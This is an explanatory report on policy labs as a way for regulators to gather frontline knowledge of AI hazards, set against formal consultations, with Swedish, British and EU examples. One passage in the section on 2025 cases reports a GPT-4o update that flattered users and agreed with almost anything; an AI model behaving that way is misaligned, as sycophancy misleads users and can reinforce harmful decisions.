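# Policy labs and AI rule-making: what they learn from the firms that use AI, and how the choice of participants biases it

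## What is a policy lab?

A policy lab is a time-limited process in which officials, firms, users and others work together on one regulatory problem and test possible rules. Governments, universities and companies have run labs on subjects as different as car rental and maternity care. Labs now also cover artificial intelligence (AI), because regulators often have to write or apply rules for it before anyone has much experience of how it behaves in use.

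PLATT, a Swedish lab on self-driving vehicles, illustrates how a policy lab works. In 2017 Sweden introduced an ordinance allowing trials of such vehicles on public roads if the Swedish Transport Agency approved each one. In *Policy lab helps drive technology development*, published by the Swedish state research institute RISE, the lawyer Kristina Andersson recalls that no company had ever applied for such a permit and the agency had never assessed one, so neither side could tell how the rule would operate. PLATT ran for about a year from late 2018 and worked with real applications. Volvo applied to run an automated city bus, and Einride, a company that develops self-driving trucks, took its own trial from application to evaluation. The two firms did the daily work together with RISE and the consultancy Combitech. They brought their problems four times to a wider group of about 25 people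 from local and national authorities and private companies. The funder's project record, Vinnova's *PLATT*, lists a grant of SEK 1.9 million.

Most of the difficulties raised in the lab concerned the permit process. *Policylab för Autonoma Transporttjänster* (Burden and Andersson, 2019) groups them under five headings: how long a permit would take, what it would cost at the agency's rate of SEK 1,400 an hour, which other laws applied, how much detail an application needed, and how officials and newcomers to the industry could understand each other. One specific problem was whether a vehicle counted as self-driving, which decided whether the company needed a trial permit. A vehicle that can make a right turn by itself counts and one that parks itself does not, but nobody was sure about a vehicle that takes over from its driver to pull in at a bus stop.

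A company could have put any of these points in a letter, but in the lab officials heard them as part of a live case and could respond. During the project, the Transport Agency clarified the steps of its application process and presented them at PLATT meetings before posting them on its website. This helped the companies that attended, but it also illustrates Burden and Andersson's concern that such firms may gain an advantage over those that do not attend, which is in tension with equality before the law. Openness was also limited, as Volvo shared the principles behind its safety argument but not its technical data.

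PLATT did not change any law. It proposed, among other things, that an independent third party could vouch for an applicant's safety analysis. An earlier Swedish lab had already suggested a similar go-between because the Transport Agency could not act as "both consultant and inspector", as the agency's investigator Patrik Sveder put it in Vinnova's *The Swedish Transport Agency paves the way for autonomous vehicles*. The agency later amended its guidelines to suggest an independent opinion in certain cases. According to Drive Sweden's *Independent assessments in trials with automated vehicles*, the new guideline did not specify when a company needs such an opinion or what it should contain, and a second lab worked on that problem in 2023 and 2024. The labs may have influenced the agency, but the order of events does not prove that they did.

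### Definitions and owners

*The New Anticipatory Governance Culture for Innovation* (Ahern, 2025) defines a policy lab as a mechanism through which policymakers or regulators study a regulatory problem with stakeholders to get help devising rules for new technologies. Each lab is limited to one issue and a set period. Rules designed with the help of the people they will affect are called co-created regulation, and Ahern regards the participants as having more equal standing than in ordinary stakeholder consultation.

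Ahern distinguishes four kinds of policy lab owner: a government body, a university or group of researchers, a private company, and a mixture. PLATT was a mixture, with public funding, a company as coordinator and a research institute as a partner. Ownership matters because the owner is usually also the convenor, the body that sets the question, invites the participants and writes up the result. PLATT's four partners, three of them commercial companies, took sole responsibility for the conclusions in its final report.

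University labs can look quite different. The Policy Institute at King's College London developed a workshop format that health researchers have used several times. *OveRcoming Adverse ChiLdhood Experiences (ORACLE)* describes one such lab, on support for children facing adversity, which brought together nine policymakers, eight academics, three clinicians and two representatives of children's charities. Another, in February 2023, dealt with hyperemesis gravidarum, a severe form of pregnancy sickness. *Advancing the women's health strategy* traces that lab to women who had had the condition and asked why they could not get the care that national guidance already recommended. PLATT, by contrast, started from the difficulties of companies seeking permits. Convenors who start from patients' complaints will probably learn different things from those who start from applicants' complaints, even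 before anyone chooses the participants.

The term "policy lab" has no settled meaning. Ahern complains of "conceptual indeterminacy", a phrase from earlier research, and lists rival names that include "living labs", "public innovation labs" and "government innovation labs". Some events called a "policy learning lab" are simply briefings for officials. Ahern's definition requires a time limit, while Vinnova's *Policy development* allows for a permanent group. Ahern's account is also not entirely consistent, since it says that policymakers or regulators establish the lab but later allows for private owners. The label is therefore a poor guide to weighing a lab's findings, and it is better to check who convened the lab, who attended and what they did.

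### How labs differ from related procedures

Four other procedures serve some of the same purposes as a policy lab. Formal consultation, the most familiar, is a published call for written comments on a proposed rule. Policy prototyping means writing a trial version of a rule and observing what happens when organisations apply it to their own products. In a regulatory sandbox, selected organisations test a product under a regulator's supervision for a limited time. In negotiated rulemaking, a United States procedure, a committee representing affected interests tries to agree on the text of a rule before the agency formally proposes it.

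| Procedure | Who convenes it | Who may take part | What it produces | Does it bind anyone? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy lab | A government body, university, company or mixture | Mostly people the convenor invites | A report, a briefing or a trial rule | No |
| Formal consultation | The ministry or regulator proposing the rule | Anyone, until the deadline | Written comments, often with an official reply | No |
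| Policy prototyping | A public body, researchers or a company | Organisations willing to try the rule on their own products | Evidence on whether the rule is clear and workable | No |
| Regulatory sandbox | A regulator | Organisations the regulator admits | Test results and guidance | Existing law and the sandbox's terms bind participants; the findings do not bind others |
| Negotiated rulemaking | A US federal agency | Committee members the agency appoints | If the committee agrees, a draft rule | Only once the agency adopts a final rule |

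Only formal consultation is open to everyone, at least in principle. In the others, someone chooses the participants, and the law controls that choice to very different degrees. Under the US Negotiated Rulemaking Act of 1990, an agency must announce the committee publicly, say which interests it is meant to represent and let people who feel left out apply for a seat. The committee normally has no more than 25 members, and its draft still goes out for public comment. No comparable statute governs policy labs, so a lab's convenor can invite participants widely, as PLATT's partners did, or narrowly.

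Private convenors are fairly common in policy prototyping. Open Loop's *Artificial Intelligence Act A Policy Prototyping Experiment* (2022) tested requirements of the European Union's AI law with partner companies such as 2021.ai of Denmark and ASC27 of Italy. Meta, the owner of Facebook, runs Open Loop and has an obvious interest in the law's content. That interest is a reason to ask who was missing from the experiment, though it does not make the findings wrong.

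In practice the categories overlap. In July 2026 Ofgem, the energy regulator for Great Britain, ran an exercise in which applicants from the energy sector stress-tested real or hypothetical uses of AI against its existing guidance and wider rules. Ofgem's *AI Reg Lab* (2026) calls the exercise a lab, though testing uses of AI against existing rules is closer to the work of a sandbox. Conversely, a Swedish pilot "sandbox" was more like a lab, in that its participants worked through hypothetical questions about an AI system for rating ability to pay. They came from six government agencies and the office of eSam, a body through which Swedish agencies cooperate on digital matters. eSam's *AI regulatorisk sandlåda fjärde iterationen* warns readers not to treat the group's assessments as binding or final.

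### From MindLab to AI

Histories of policy labs usually start with Denmark's MindLab. The Danish government set it up in 2002 as an innovation unit inside the ministries and closed it in 2018. Its designers and social researchers studied how citizens and businesses experienced public rules and services. The United Kingdom and the European Union set up their own labs in 2014. The UK Policy Lab is a team of civil servants that involves users in designing and testing policy. The EU Policy Lab belongs to the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service, and has made fictional objects from possible futures to get people talking about technologies that do not yet exist.

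Swedish labs have stayed closer to the text of regulations. RISE began its first transport case, on car sharing between private individuals, in 2018. Later cases covered cameras on buses, machine-readable traffic rules and self-driving buses in depots. The innovation agency Vinnova has paid for much of this work, and it also organises temporary labs with public authorities under a government assignment. Vinnova says the aim is regulations that "stimulate rather than hinder innovation".

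That aim affects what a lab is likely to find. Participants who meet to discuss obstacles to a product will mention hazards in passing. Hazards did come up in PLATT. Burden and Andersson suggested, for instance, that the industry could pool the reports that companies file after each trial, including incident reports, and publish them every year in anonymous form. But PLATT's stated goals were about successful applications, and nobody had asked it to search for dangers.

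The Swedish programme has a similar make-up. RISE's *Drive Sweden Policy Lab* lists 19 partners for 2023–25, most of them companies, including Scania, Einride and several car-rental and car-sharing firms. The Swedish Transport Administration is the only Swedish national agency on the list, which includes no organisation of passengers, drivers or other road users. The imbalance is clear, even though the list does not show who attended, and the Transport Agency and the association of Swedish municipalities and regions sat in a reference group for one of the cases.

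In January 2023 a group of Swedish agencies proposed policy labs to prepare for the EU's AI law. They estimated that the labs alone could save the public sector SEK 40 million, according to *Uppdrag att främja offentlig förvaltnings förmåga att använda AI* by Digg, Sweden's agency for digital government. A later project suggests that the work is harder than this forecast implies. From June 2024 to June 2025 RISE held workshops on AI with market surveillance authorities, which check whether products on sale comply with the law. The project only partly met its goals. Its members admit in Vinnova's *Capacity enhancement for more efficient AI regulation* (2025) that they "underestimated how difficult it would be" for researchers and authorities to understand each other's fields. Such candour is useful because most accounts of labs come from the people who ran them. Ahern likewise notes that much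 of the literature consists of guides and practitioners' reports.

### Providers, deployers and the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, divides responsibility for AI systems between providers, who develop them and put them on the market, and deployers, who use them in their own work. In the European Commission's example, the developer of a CV-screening tool is the provider, and a bank that uses it to sort job applicants is a deployer. An organisation that modifies a high-risk system may itself become a provider and take on the heavier duties, as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Modifying AI Under the EU AI Act* explains.

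Those heavier duties cover risk management, data quality, technical documentation, record-keeping, information for deployers, human oversight, and accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Deployers of high-risk systems have fewer duties, including following the provider's instructions, assigning competent people to oversee the system and monitoring its performance. Experts have not agreed on what level is good enough for many of the properties the Act requires, according to *MARLA* (Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen and colleagues, 2026). A provider can therefore measure its CV tool's error rate and still not know whether the result satisfies the law. *The Bathtub of European AI Governance* (2026) links such doubt about the Act's meaning to hesitation among companies, which helps explain why they might give their time to a lab.

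The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already covers (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, National Law Review, July 2026). Buscemi and colleagues note that each member state now has until 2 August 2027 to set up at least one national AI sandbox, a year longer than the original Act allowed.

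Providers and deployers also know different things. The developer of the CV tool knows how it built and tested the system, while the bank's recruiters see how the tool performs with real applicants, in a busy week or for an unusual job. They may notice that it handles foreign qualifications badly, and they may have found a workaround that nobody has written down. Frontline safety knowledge is what such people know about how a system fails and how they cope. These failures are often deployment hazards, meaning ways of causing harm that depend on where the system is used, who uses it and whom they use it on. A provider's tests can easily miss them.

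The case for policy labs on AI rests largely on the hope that they can reach this knowledge. It raises the questions of whether a lab brings out hazards that a formal consultation would miss, and whether the choice of participants distorts what the lab finds, particularly when industry chooses them or fills most of the seats. This distortion is a form of selection bias, the gap between what a lab finds and what it would have found if its participants had represented everyone concerned. At worst, it could lead to regulatory capture, where rules serve the regulated industry instead of the public. No one seems to have run a controlled experiment that puts the same draft rule through both a lab and a consultation, so the evidence has to come from records of individual labs and research on related procedures.

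## What do deployers know about AI hazards that a formal consultation misses?

Suppose a clinic buys an AI note-taker, software that listens to an appointment and drafts the entry for the patient's record. After a few months the doctors may have developed a workaround, such as repeating the names of two medicines that the software confuses. A nurse may have caught a wrong dose before it reached the pharmacy, a near miss that could have hurt someone. Some doctors may sign drafts unread at the end of a long day, a misuse that few people would mention unprompted. The drafts may be poor when an interpreter is in the room or the patient has slurred speech. They may also get worse after an update the clinic did not ask for, a problem known as drift.

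Some of this frontline safety knowledge may reach the provider through customer support, but a clinic has little reason to report a problem its staff have already learned to handle.

The Danish safety researcher Erik Hollnagel distinguishes "work as imagined", the version that designers, managers and regulators have in mind when they write instructions, from "work as done", which is what people do when they are short of time or information. In *Safety-I and Safety-II* (2014), he argues that the same everyday adjustments explain why work usually goes well and why it occasionally goes badly. A workaround can therefore be a safeguard as well as a breach of procedure. At the clinic, repeating the names of medicines may be all that keeps the wrong one out of the record. A rule-writer who does not know about the habit cannot protect it or make the provider fix the fault.

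The economist Friedrich Hayek made a similar point about whole economies in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945). He argued that much valuable knowledge concerns "the particular circumstances of time and place" and never reaches a central planner, because it does not fit into statistics. He proposed leaving decisions to the people on the spot and letting prices coordinate them. But prices are a poor signal of AI hazards. A clinic that catches the note-taker's mistakes pays the same subscription as one that overlooks them, and the patients who bear the risk do not choose the software. Somebody has to collect such knowledge in another way if rules are to take account of it.

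### Two cases from 2025

In July 2025 *Fortune* reported that a London patient without diabetes had received an invitation to a diabetes screening. An AI-generated summary in his medical record listed the disease. The doctors' practice had a member of staff check such summaries, and according to the National Health Service that person spotted the mistake but then became distracted and saved the original version instead of the corrected one. A test of the tool's accuracy might have revealed the false diagnosis, but it could not have revealed the saving error, which arose from an interruption and from the way the staff saved their work.

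The other case is better documented, because the provider published its own account. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. Three days later it began to withdraw the update, after users complained that the model flattered them and agreed with almost anything. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), evaluations before release had generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. A few expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy, as this excessive agreement is called, and went ahead. The company later treated the episode as a safety problem, since the model could reinforce a user's anger or encourage an impulsive decision. It also admitted that it had paid too little attention to how many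 people asked ChatGPT for personal advice.

In this case, right after an update, users found a deployment hazard that the provider's tests had missed. But most of the complaints came from individuals, who made them publicly within days, so nobody needed a lab or a consultation to hear them. A hospital or bank usually sees its system's errors in private, which makes its knowledge harder to collect.

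*Envisioning Stakeholder-Action Pairs to Mitigate Negative Impacts of AI* (Barnett, Kieslich and colleagues, 2025) argues that EU law requires companies to deal with risks they can reasonably foresee, but most assessment methods start from a checklist of known harms, which leaves little room for effects that appear only once people use a system. Barnett and colleagues believe that laypeople's knowledge of their own situations can supply what experts miss, but their study does not test this. They gave laypeople fictional scenarios about AI in the news media and asked who should do what about the harms described. The answers are opinions about imagined failures, not reports of real ones such as a nurse's account of a wrong dose.

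### How written comments lose it

In the United States, formal consultation on a rule is called notice and comment. The proposing agency must consider the comments before it issues the final rule. Yackee (2019), in *The Politics of Rulemaking in the United States*, sums up the public's position as a right to participate without a right to influence. Several features of this procedure make it a poor way to collect frontline safety knowledge, and most of them apply in other countries too.

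Formal consultations miss some of what deployers know partly because of the questions officials ask. They usually ask for views on a text or a policy, and rarely about daily practice. When the White House sought ideas for its AI Action Plan in February 2025, the stated purpose was to define "the priority policy actions needed to sustain and enhance America's AI dominance", according to *Comments Received in Response to: Request for Information*, a web page of NITRD, the federal office that gathered the replies. A clinic could have replied with a list of its AI note-taker's errors, but the White House had asked for policies.

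Companies that use AI without selling it seem to have treated the consultation as a chance to state a position. In *The People Have Spoken*, Carvão, Yashiro and Jeloka (2025) closely read the replies of three such companies. Johnson & Johnson asked for voluntary standards, PepsiCo stressed workforce development and responsible deployment, and the bank JPMorgan Chase described its "thorough, well-established risk and control framework". None of the passages quoted in the paper describes a system going wrong. Extracts from three replies are weak evidence, but they are consistent with this interpretation.

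What a reply reveals also depends on who writes it. In a large organisation, the writers are usually lawyers or public-affairs staff, who do not operate the system. Yackee notes that interest groups often comment to put their views on record in case they later challenge the rule in court. A frank description of their own failures would not help such a challenge. Many smaller organisations leave the reply to a trade association, which has to find a position that all its members can accept and so is likely to leave out one member's trouble with one product.

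Comments on AI show some evidence of this legal style. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) analysed 2,664 comments on 40 US government proposals and requests for information about AI. In comments of equal length, trade associations and coalitions cited legal sources about 3.3 times as often as individual businesses did. The finding covers only citations, and an association that cites a statute can also pass on a member's experience.

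Publicity is another obstacle. Even a hospital that did not fear enforcement might hesitate to describe a near miss, because officials normally publish the comments they receive, and its patients, insurer and supplier could read them. Some governments reduce this exposure by accepting confidential or anonymous submissions. Aaronson and Moreno (2025), in *Lost in Translation*, compared consultations on AI in Australia, Colombia and the United States. Australia published only 447 of its 510 submissions because some respondents had asked for confidentiality. In the American consultation, 81 of the 241 individuals who replied gave no name, though some mentioned their profession. An employee could reply this way to report a problem that the employer would rather keep quiet.

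Small deployers may face an obstacle before publicity becomes a concern. To comment, they have to know that a rule is being prepared and how and when to respond, which Yackee considers a high bar for most people. The White House allowed a little over five weeks for comments on the Action Plan. A clinic with four doctors doesn't employ anyone to watch for such deadlines, as a large technology company does.

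Timing also limits what a comment can achieve. American draft rules used to be short and vague but are now often what Yackee calls "fully formed policy documents", partly because interested groups have already talked to the agency. Courts expect the published draft to give notice of the changes an agency is considering, so an agency that learns of a completely new hazard from a comment may have to publish another draft before it can act.

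Agencies do revise their drafts in response to comments. *When Will They Listen?*, a study of US rules with large economic effects, found that agencies made changes on 42 percent of the issues that commenters raised. Requests to clarify the wording succeeded more than half the time, and requests for substantive changes considerably less often. Tran and colleagues cite a less encouraging study by Alexander Love of 854 federal rules from 2017 to 2023, in which about two-thirds of agencies' references to comments came with no change to the binding text. The percentages do not conflict, because the two studies count different things. They suggest that a commenter who wants a clearer definition is more likely to succeed than one who thinks the draft overlooks a danger.

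Finally, research that Yackee reviews suggests that rule-writers give more weight to technical and data-driven arguments than to personal ones. That is often sensible, since one story can't show how common a problem is. But frontline safety knowledge usually begins as an account of one incident. A nurse who caught one wrong dose does not know the error rate, and the provider, who might be able to work it out, may not know that the error exists.

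### Who replies

If many deployers took part in consultations, some of their knowledge might get through despite these obstacles. *A Bias Towards Business?* (Yackee and Yackee, 2006), the best-known American study, examined over 30 rules and almost 1,700 comments from 1994 to 2001. It found that business commenters had an important influence on the content of final rules and that other commenters did not. Business influence grew as the share of business commenters rose. In a breakdown that appears to come from the same research, the Center for Progressive Reform, a US research and advocacy group, reports that businesses filed 57 percent of the comments, governments 19 percent and everyone else 22 percent.

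These results may not carry over to AI, because the rules dealt with matters such as workplace safety, railways and highways, long before the present generation of AI. The study compared what commenters wanted with what agencies did, and Yackee warns that a bias towards business does not necessarily amount to regulatory capture.

Røed and Wøien Hansen analysed more than 350 online consultations by the European Commission to see when participation is biased towards business. They expected a wider range of groups to reply when an issue was prominent, because citizens' groups then have more to gain from being seen to take part. Prominence reduced the bias, but only on issues of below-average technical complexity. On complex issues, the resources needed to give an expert answer seem to keep smaller groups away. Many AI rules are both prominent and complex, so public attention alone may not get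 these groups to take part.

In *Who feeds information to regulators?*, Beyers and Arras (2019) counted 6,442 contributions to 358 consultations held in 2013 and 2014 by the EU's specialised agencies, which regulate fields such as banking, medicines and aviation. Companies and associations from the regulated industry supplied 57.7 percent of the contributions, while groups such as consumer organisations, environmental groups and trade unions supplied only 5 percent. In banking, the industry's share was 86 percent.

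Beyers and Arras also separate the regulated industry from other businesses, which is as close as any of these studies comes to separating providers from deployers. In consultations by the chemicals agency, businesses outside the chemical industry, including carmakers, supplied 46 percent of the contributions and chemical companies 33 percent. Organisations that merely use a product evidently reply in large numbers under some conditions, perhaps when a rule could deprive them of something they need. The comparison with AI deployers is imperfect because the EU AI Act regulates them directly.

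The table sets these figures beside recent consultations on AI.

| Consultation | Replies counted | Who replied | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| US rules from four agencies, 1994–2001 | Comments on 40 rules | Business 57%, government 19%, others 22% | Center for Progressive Reform |
| EU agencies, 2013–14 | 6,442 | Regulated industry 58%, other business 14%, public authorities 12%, experts 11%, non-business groups 5% | Beyers and Arras |
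| Australia, responsible AI, 2023 | 447 | Individuals 36%, firms 24%, research bodies 15%, non-profits 15%, trade associations 7% | Aaronson and Moreno |
| United States, AI models with published weights, 2024 | 326 | Individuals 74%, firms 9%, research bodies 8%, non-profits 5%, trade associations 3% | Aaronson and Moreno |
| Colombia, AI roadmap, 2024 | 73 | Academia 58%, private sector 25%, public bodies 11%, civil society groups 4% | Aaronson and Moreno |
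| US AI Action Plan, 2025 | 10,068 | "Civil Society" 93%, smaller technology firms and investors 2%, large technology firms 0.2%, discarded 5% | Carvão and colleagues |

Businesses do not always send most of the replies to AI consultations. Individuals were the largest group of respondents in Australia and in the 2024 American consultation, and academics were the largest in Colombia. The replies on the Action Plan look even more lopsided, with 9,318 from "Civil Society", 249 from smaller technology companies and investors, and 16 from large technology companies.

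The label "Civil Society" is misleading, however. Carvão and colleagues had a language model sort the replies, and told it to put individuals, universities, governments, trade associations and every large company outside the technology sector in that group. A bank that uses AI to screen loan applications is therefore grouped with an illustrator worried about copyright and an association of technology companies. The sorting seems reliable, since two different models agreed on the type of institution about 99 percent of the time in a trial, but the categories can't be used to count the deployers who replied.

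The volume of replies also did not guarantee information about hazards in use. The model could assign only one main outlook to 463 of the "Civil Society" replies. According to Carvão and colleagues, these replies expressed deep distrust of AI without detailed recommendations, and a dominant complaint was that developers had taken creative work without permission. That grievance is serious, but it concerns how companies build AI systems and gives little information about how a system fails in a hospital or a bank.

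Researchers also exclude some comments from their analyses. Tran and colleagues began with 13,698 comments and left out 10,452 that were shorter than two pages, at least 8,327 of them from individuals. This made sense for a study of citations, but it would also have excluded a nurse's two-paragraph account of a near miss. Businesses submitted 709 of the remaining comments, more than any other group. For comments of equal length, universities, governments, civil society organisations and trade associations cited 1.7 to 2.4 times as many sources as businesses did. Tran and colleagues infer that companies rely on their status and "organizational experience" more than on outside evidence.

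One would hope to find frontline safety knowledge in organisational experience. But a company that cites no research may be describing what its staff see every day, or it may simply be asserting that its products are safe. Counting citations does not show which, and the study does not distinguish companies that build AI from those that use it. The claim that consultations miss what deployers know therefore rests on how the procedure works and who tends to reply. Nobody seems to have measured the loss directly, though a researcher could do so by searching the published comments for first-hand reports of failures and checking who wrote them.

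### The case for consultation

A consultation can reach far more people than a policy lab. PLATT, the Swedish lab on self-driving vehicles, consulted a group of about 25 people, while the White House received over 10,000 replies in a few weeks. *Countering Bias?*, a study of more than 350 major European Commission cases between 2011 and 2016, found that open online consultations were more inclusive than the Commission's other formats, such as conferences and closed meetings. A hazard that affects one clinic in a thousand is unlikely to come up among 25 people unless the convenor knows whom to invite, whereas the clinic can respond to an open call without an invitation.

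An open consultation may draw unrepresentative replies. The European Commission acknowledges that its online consultations suffer from self-selection, because people with strong views or a direct interest are more likely to answer. A small consultation can still attract a fair mixture. The draft of *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) drew just over 60 responses, and academia, industry and civil society each supplied at least a quarter. But nobody planned that balance, and the same open call might have produced a very different one.

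Consultations also leave a public record. The European Commission's *'Better regulation' toolbox 2023* (2023) lists transparency and legitimacy among the reasons for consulting. In the United States, a court is more likely to overturn a rule if the agency ignored important comments. Competitors and campaigners can read what a company told the government and point out errors. The studies of who replies were possible only because officials kept the comments and named most of the senders.

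Australia's 2023 consultation shows how easily this advantage is lost in meetings. The government held roundtables and an online town hall, which together recorded 549 attendances, more than the number of written submissions. Aaronson and Moreno could classify the published submissions but not the people at the events, because the government released no details of who attended. The discussions may have raised points that the submissions did not, but outsiders cannot tell whose experience the discussions reflected.

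Some of the weaknesses of consultation also come from poor design, which officials could correct. Røed and Wøien Hansen recommend clearer guidance and explicit questions on complex subjects. Beyers and Arras conclude that consulting early in the policy process brings in more groups from outside the regulated industry. The European Court of Auditors reviewed a sample of the Commission's consultations and judged the framework to be of a high standard, but found that the Commission needed to do more to reach people. Colombia's form asked respondents about their field of work and relevant experience, which would help officials recognise answers from practitioners.

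A regulator could go further and ask deployers to describe the last time an AI system failed and what the staff did about it. This would take little effort and would probably bring in some reports that a request for comments on draft rules does not. Written answers would still be hard to follow up. If a clinic writes that its doctors "always check the draft", an official reading the reply months later cannot easily ask what they check for, how long it takes, or what happens on a busy afternoon.

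## How does a policy lab draw out what participants know?

In a policy lab, an official can ask a clinic's doctors follow-up questions on the spot. This is probably a lab's main advantage over a written consultation, because much frontline safety knowledge is tacit, meaning people act on it without putting it into words. A doctor who has learned to repeat the names of two medicines for an AI note-taker may no longer notice the habit, and so would not mention it in a letter.

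*Using Policy Labs as a process to bring evidence closer to public policymaking* (Hinrichs-Krapels, Bailey and colleagues, 2020) explains how the Policy Institute at King's College London ran 15 labs between 2015 and 2019. Each took 20 to 40 days of staff time, although the event itself usually lasted a day or less. The labs aimed to bring research to policymakers, so a convenor who wants to learn from people who use AI has to adapt the method. The paper also has little on drafting and testing a trial rule. Better examples of that come from Sweden and from policy prototyping.

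### Preparing the lab

A policy lab starts by framing the problem, and Hinrichs-Krapels and colleagues warn that it is easy to underestimate how much thought the right question needs. National guidance already included weight-loss surgery as a treatment option for type 2 diabetes, so the organisers of their 2015 lab asked what kept suitable patients from having the operation. The wording matters just as much for AI. Asking "What happened the last time a draft was wrong?" invites participants to describe their experience, which is more informative than the yes that everyone is likely to give to "Should doctors check AI drafts?"

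A narrow question makes a lab manageable, but it also excludes parts of the problem. According to *Spanning the boundaries between policy, politics and science to solve wicked problems*, labs deliberately reduce a problem's complexity until someone can design a solution. Labs on digital government, for example, worked on specific services, such as a mobile app, rather than the wider problem. Similarly, a lab on how doctors check drafts might never hear that the drafts got worse after a software update.

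The convenor then maps the rules that already apply and the people they affect. For the AI note-taker, the convenor could follow one entry from the appointment to the pharmacy. The list would then include a pharmacist, who never uses the software but may catch errors that the doctors do not hear about.

The King's guide recommends inviting the people a policy is supposed to benefit, since they may have the most direct experience of what fails, and likely opponents, who may know why a change would not work. A lab on the note-taker would need a doctor who uses it every day as well as the manager who bought it. The choice of participants can bias the findings even if the convenor runs the lab well.

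Everyone receives a briefing pack before a King's lab. It sets out the evidence that most experts accept, so the meeting can focus on gaps and disagreements. The team included only high-quality studies. That is sensible for research, but it would exclude a nurse's account of one wrong dose, and the nurse might conclude that such accounts do not count. Participants could partly correct this at the start of the day by pointing out what the pack had missed. A convenor looking for AI hazards could go further and ask each deployer to bring an example of a failure.

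### Working on a real case

A typical King's lab lasted six hours and moved between small groups and full sessions. The organisers often hired an outside facilitator, who needed skill in handling a group more than knowledge of the subject. They told participants it was safe to disagree. In some sessions, participants first proposed ideas without regard to practical limits, then narrowed them to realistic steps. The team also tried competitive games and art materials. The UK Policy Lab has since developed RegBox, a set of serious games in which officials and stakeholders make regulatory decisions together (*Reflecting on 10 years of design, innovation and people-centred approaches in policy*, 2024).

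These techniques help people to talk, but a facilitator who asks "What are the barriers to further implementation?", an example from the King's guide, is still asking for an opinion. Walking through a real task is more likely to reveal a habit. Suppose a doctor uses the note-taker in a mock appointment while an official and one of the provider's engineers watch. The doctor says the name of a medicine twice. When the official asks why, the doctor explains that the software confuses it with another medicine. The engineer, who has never heard of the problem, asks whether it happens with every voice. Within a few minutes, the group has learned about a fault and the workaround that hides it.

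Officials can ask users follow-up questions only when both are in the same room, which does not always happen. Vinnova's *Smart policy development paves the way for a sustainable future* describes a lab at the Swedish Tax Agency on the sharing economy. The lab began with in-depth interviews with citizens. Employees from different departments then used the results to develop ideas and prototypes in an in-house workshop. Vinnova credits the lab with new rules and a better understanding of taxpayers. But citizens apparently did not attend the workshop, so employees could not ask them further questions there.

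### Trying out a draft rule

Drafting a trial rule brings out a different sort of knowledge, because people who agree on a principle often discover that they read the text differently. For example, a draft might say, "A member of staff must check every AI-generated summary before saving it." A doctor might take "check" to mean reading quickly for obvious mistakes, while the provider might think of clicking an approval button and the official of comparing the summary with the patient's earlier records.

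Participants can then apply the text to a real incident. The London practice that recorded a false diagnosis of diabetes would have complied with this rule, because a staff member checked the summary and spotted the error, but then saved the wrong version. Someone who had worked there could tell the group that the rule should also cover the saved record.

A lab can also begin with a text that officials have drafted. *When Research Evidence and Healthcare Policy Collide* reports on a lab that followed the King's method and dealt with cancer care for teenagers and young adults. The service already had a draft specification, so the organisers concentrated on how hospitals could implement it.

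Researchers who study teamwork call drafts and other things that people use in this way "boundary negotiating artifacts". *Bathtubs, Boundaries, and Sandboxes* (Deckenbrunnen, Buscemi and colleagues, 2026) applies the term to the EU AI Act. It starts from the "boundary object", something that several groups share but see differently. For instance, engineers see a tool for sorting job applicants as a product to build, lawyers see it as a case to assess, and the firm that uses it sees it as a system to manage. When the groups have too little common understanding to work together, they need a boundary negotiating artifact, such as a draft, table, checklist or prototype, to change and argue over until they understand each other well enough. A draft rule can serve as one because a person who wants to change a word has to explain what it means in their own work.

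Deckenbrunnen and colleagues discuss a software version of the same idea, the Sandbox Configurator, which researchers have proposed for AI sandboxes. Lawyers, engineers and others would write down, in a form a computer can read, what a test should cover. Comparing successive versions would show where the groups agree and differ, and once the versions hardly changed, the participants would have settled on a meaning.

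That last inference is doubtful because changes also stop when a small clinic gives up arguing with a provider's engineers. Deckenbrunnen and colleagues warn that unequal power and expertise can distort the negotiation. Their argument is theoretical and draws on studies of engineering and research teams. They believe they are the first to apply the concept to regulation and leave open how well it fits.

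The last step before the handover is to test the rule outside the meeting, as organisations did with parts of the EU AI Act in labs run by Meta and in Leuven. The clinic could follow the checking rule for two weeks and count how often staff skipped it. From 2021 to 2023, the Swedish Agency for Marine and Water Management led a lab on making producers responsible for discarded fishing nets and other gear. According to Vinnova's *Smart policy development within producer responsibility for fishing gear*, a description written by the project's members, the project tested collection and reporting in practice, developed ways to deal with free riders and clarified what counts as fishing gear.

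### The plastic-litter lab

The clearest testimony that a policy lab can bring out something new comes from Sebastian Dahlgren Axelsson, innovation strategist at the Swedish Environmental Protection Agency, in Vinnova's *The Swedish Environmental Protection Agency developed smarter policy instruments with positive effects*. He had noticed that when the agency prepared a proposal, it rarely reached the people whom the proposal would directly affect. Staff did a lot of theoretical analysis and often collected views from trade associations, which tended to have good general opinions.

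Axelsson heard about policy labs at a Vinnova seminar. A colleague was in charge of a government commission to propose measures against plastic litter, and they decided to try the method there. Vinnova helped them plan the lab and hire a service design agency to help with the practical work. The lab ran from May to September. The group held ten working meetings of a couple of hours each, and between meetings it used tests, observations, in-depth interviews and experiments to check its ideas before taking them further.

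Observation is valuable here because people describe their own behaviour too favourably. Soutukorva Swanberg, Wallström and Gravert (2018), in *Beteenden bakom nedskräpning*, studied littering for the agency between May and September 2018, apparently for the same commission. Two-thirds of the 1,000 people surveyed said they would never leave plastic litter on the ground. The researchers suspect that this understates the problem, partly because people forget and partly because they answer as the person they would like to be. A two-hour conversation with 12 young people added a motive to those in the survey. Some young people feel entitled to leave litter when they have paid for a service and know that somebody will clean up. A doctor who claims to check every draft may also sincerely believe it and be wrong.

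By September the lab had several ideas that the group had not had time to explore, and two proposals for policy instruments that it had tested through in-depth interviews. Axelsson intended to refine both proposals and put them in the commission's final report. He told Vinnova he was "quite sure that they would not have emerged" in the usual way, because the agency would not have got as far or spoken to so many of the people affected.

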